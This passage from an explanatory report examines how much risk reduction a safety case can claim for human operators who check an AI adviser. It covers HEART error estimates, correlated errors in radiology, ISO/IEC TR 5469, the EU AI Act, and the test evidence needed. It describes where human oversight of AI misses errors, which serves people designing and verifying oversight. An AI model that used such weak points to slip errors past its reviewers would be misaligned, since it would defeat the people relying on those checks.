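Companies can also claim too much by counting related protections separately. The International Society of Automation (ISA, 2016) describes designers who claimed a risk reduction factor of ten for a control system, then another ten for an alarm on the same system because the alarm had its own sensors. ISA questions whether this is good practice and suggests that the combined factor of 100 might be the most anyone should claim, partly because the protection includes a person.

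These conventions do not transfer easily to a machine-learning adviser. HSE's guidance for safety-related alarms calls for an obvious alarm and a simple written response that is always the same. When software overlooks a bleed, the radiologist has no alarm and no such response to follow. In the experiments described earlier, breast-screening readers missed 61% of the cancers that their software had missed, and programmers failed to fix 61% of an AI agent's hidden errors. Each result corresponds to a credit of about 1.6. The researchers had chosen or planted those errors, so 1.6 is not an estimate for ordinary work, but the results make a credit of ten a poor default.

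### Calculating a failure rate with HEART

Analysts can also estimate how often an operator will fail at a particular task. A common method is the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which J. C. Williams proposed in 1985. The analyst chooses one of nine general types of task, each with a basic error probability, and then applies penalties for conditions that make errors more likely:

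P(error) = basic probability × [(penalty − 1) × proportion + 1] × …

Each condition has its own bracket. The proportion, from 0 to 1, is the analyst's judgement of how strongly the condition applies. If the result is above 1, the analyst treats failure as certain.

Bell and Holroyd (2009), in *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, give an example in which someone follows a procedure to restore a system to its normal state. The basic error probability is 0.003. Inexperience multiplies it by 1.8, having to use the opposite of a familiar technique by 6, and misjudging the risk by 3.4. The resulting error probability is 0.11, which is too high for a safety case to claim that the operator reduces risk by a factor of ten.

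The penalties most relevant to a takeover are among the largest. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) reports that unfamiliarity with a task can make errors about 17 times more likely, time pressure about 11 times, and boredom only about 1.4 times. If these penalties are right, years of uneventful monitoring raise the risk of error more by making emergencies unfamiliar than by boring the operator.

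HEART gives very different failure probabilities for a reactor operator depending on how the analyst describes the operator's job. HPOG's *Human reliability analysis*, a briefing for the oil and gas industry, gives an average failure probability of 0.16 for a complex task that demands a high level of comprehension and skill. That description fits an operator who must work out whether the alarm or the screen is wrong. If the analyst applies a tenth of the full penalties for unfamiliarity and time pressure, they multiply the probability by 2.6 and 2, raising it to 0.83. Applying a twentieth raises it to 0.43.

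Suppose the plant has a rule that the operator must close the valve whenever this alarm sounds, whatever the screen shows. The analyst might then class the job as following a procedure, with a basic probability of 0.003. With a tenth of the same two penalties, she fails about 1.6% of the time, which raises the credit from 1.2 to 64. Such a rule could make her more reliable, because she no longer has to diagnose the fault. But the 1.6% figure is valid only if she would still follow the rule after seven months of correct readings on the screen.

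Some evidence supports HEART. Bell and Holroyd describe a test in which 30 practitioners each estimated error probabilities for 30 tasks whose true rates the researchers knew. Ten practitioners used HEART, and their estimates correlated significantly with the true rates, as did estimates from two other methods. However, Bell and Holroyd warn that two analysts can calculate very different probabilities for the same task.

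There is less evidence for the penalties. Bell and Williams, one of whom invented HEART, went through about 25,000 papers and other sources and found only 180 papers with usable data. They kept 32 of the 38 original penalties, some only because they found nothing new to challenge the old value. The method also predates modern machine-learning advisers. An analyst could use the penalty for misjudging risk to represent complacency, but it would be better to measure how often people miss the adviser's errors.

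### When the same cases defeat both

Multiplying the adviser's error rate by the operator's gives the rate at which both are wrong only if their errors are independent. In that case, if the software were wrong on 1% of scans and the radiologist on 10%, both would be wrong on 0.1%. The formula at the start of this section uses the radiologist's miss rate *on the scans that the software gets wrong*, which may be much higher than her usual error rate.

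Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hospital reads 10,000 ordinary scans and 100 unusual ones a year, such as scans of patients with rare implants:

| | Ordinary scans | Unusual scans |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 10,000 | 100 |
| Software wrong | 0.1% (10 scans) | 40% (40 scans) |
| Radiologist wrong, reading alone | 2% (200 scans) | 50% (50 scans) |
| Both wrong | 0.2 scans | 20 scans |

Overall, the software is wrong on 50 scans and the radiologist on 250. Multiplying their overall error rates predicts that both will be wrong on about 1.2 scans a year, but the true figure is 20.2. Within each group their errors are independent, and the radiologist hasn't seen the software's answers. The estimate fails only because unusual scans are hard for both of them. In general:

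P(both wrong) = average adviser error rate × average operator error rate + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two error rates rise and fall together from one kind of case to another. Here it accounts for 19 of the 20 shared errors.

This seems to happen in practice. In the lung pathology trial described earlier, the pathologists' overall error rate without help would give a credit of nearly six, but their error rate on the cases the model got wrong gives at most 1.5.

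The operator and the adviser can also share a source of information. Gan and Gan give the example of a reviewer and a second AI model that rely on the same incorrect reference material. HSE expects a plant's protections to be independent, for example by using different technologies, and requires companies to consider common-cause failures. A radiologist is more independent of the software if she knows something it doesn't. In an example from Baum and Laux, she considers the patient's history as well as the image.

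HEART cannot correct for shared errors because it doesn't model dependence between them. Bell and Holroyd describe two methods from the nuclear industry that model dependence, THERP and SPAR-H. SPAR-H rates the dependence between tasks on a scale from zero to complete. But it was developed for cases in which one human error makes another more likely, so an analyst would need separate evidence about how often a person and a program fail together.

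A safety case cannot assume that adding a person helps. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) conclude from experiments that people working with AI often do worse than the better of the two working alone. They caution that the largest meta-analysis supporting this conclusion combined very different experiments, mostly with older and simpler systems.

### International standards and the AI Act

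*Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' identical edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, likewise states that a human supervisor sometimes fails to reduce risk enough and can introduce new risks. In its example, a driver who doesn't know that there is black ice on the road can't understand why his automated car is driving so carefully, so he takes control.

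Better information might have stopped the operator. The report suggests giving the supervisor a second system, such as a simulation, that shows the likely outcome of each decision. This might help a plant operator with several minutes to spare, but it would be less useful to a driver on ice, who has much less time.

The report also classifies AI by its role in safety. The strictest requirements apply to AI that is part of a safety function, such as an emergency shutdown. AI outside that function still needs attention if it can affect the function indirectly, for example by changing how often the plant needs the shutdown. An AI that recommends reactor settings could do this even though an operator makes every decision.

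ISO and IEC are developing a successor, the technical specification TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. BSI, the British standards body, says the scope is unchanged from the original. It covers AI within safety functions, conventional protections for systems that use AI, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The examples part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

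Baum and Laux interpret Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the rule on oversight and automation bias described earlier, as requiring that people be prepared and able to intervene, not just put in the right position. Gan and Gan add that Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but they note that the Act does not specify how to maintain this competence once AI does the routine work, or how to verify it for periods when the AI is unavailable. A hospital could therefore comply with both articles without having a miss rate to put in its safety case.

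These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

### Evidence that would justify a credit

The most important evidence is the rate at which operators miss the adviser's actual errors under normal working conditions. To support a factor of ten, operators would have to catch all of at least 29 such errors. If their true miss rate were 10%, they would catch all 29 less than 5% of the time. If they miss one, the test needs at least 46 errors. To support a factor of 100, they would have to catch 299 out of 299.

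The better adviser in the first example makes two dangerous errors a year, so the hospital would wait more than 14 years to see 29 of them. It would instead have to collect errors from other hospitals or plant known ones among ordinary scans. Planted errors show only how well people catch those kinds of error, so a test using only small bleeds would provide little evidence about fractures. The hospital should also test several radiologists, since the credit has to hold for whoever is on shift.

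For the outage part of the formula, the hospital needs to test radiologists' unaided performance repeatedly. Gan and Gan point out that these tests should use the kinds of cases an outage would bring. If the software fails because a new scanner produces images it can't read, the radiologist will face unfamiliar images too. Performance may also change during the outage. In their simulation, people at the organisation with the best machine rebuilt their skills, and after ten periods they detected 71.5% of errors, up from 21.5%. They could have detected 50.6% from the start by accepting false alarms on 20% of correct cases instead of 5%. A hospital with enough capacity might accept more false alarms by sending more patients for a second scan.

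The safety case must also compare the time operators take with the time they have. If reactor operators have two minutes to close a valve and 15% take longer in realistic tests, the safety case can claim that they reduce risk by a factor of at most about seven, even if all of them eventually close the right valve.

All these measurements can go out of date. The Bureau of Indian Standards' edition warns that an adviser's performance can degrade when new data differ from the data it learned from, and that systems which keep learning can depart from their original specification. A safety case should therefore state in advance which changes require new tests:

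- a new version of the adviser, even a more accurate one
- a fall in the adviser's own accuracy on recent cases
- new equipment, or a different mix of patients
- longer or more frequent outages
- less time for each case
- new operators who have trained only with the adviser

Engineers are most likely to overlook the first of these, because an improvement seems to need no new safety argument.

Until the hospital has this evidence, it can calculate the harm assuming that the radiologist catches none of the adviser's errors. With the better adviser, two errors a year would then get through while the software is running. If the hospital can accept that, it doesn't need to claim credit for her checking and can concentrate on the outages, where most of the harm in the example occurs.
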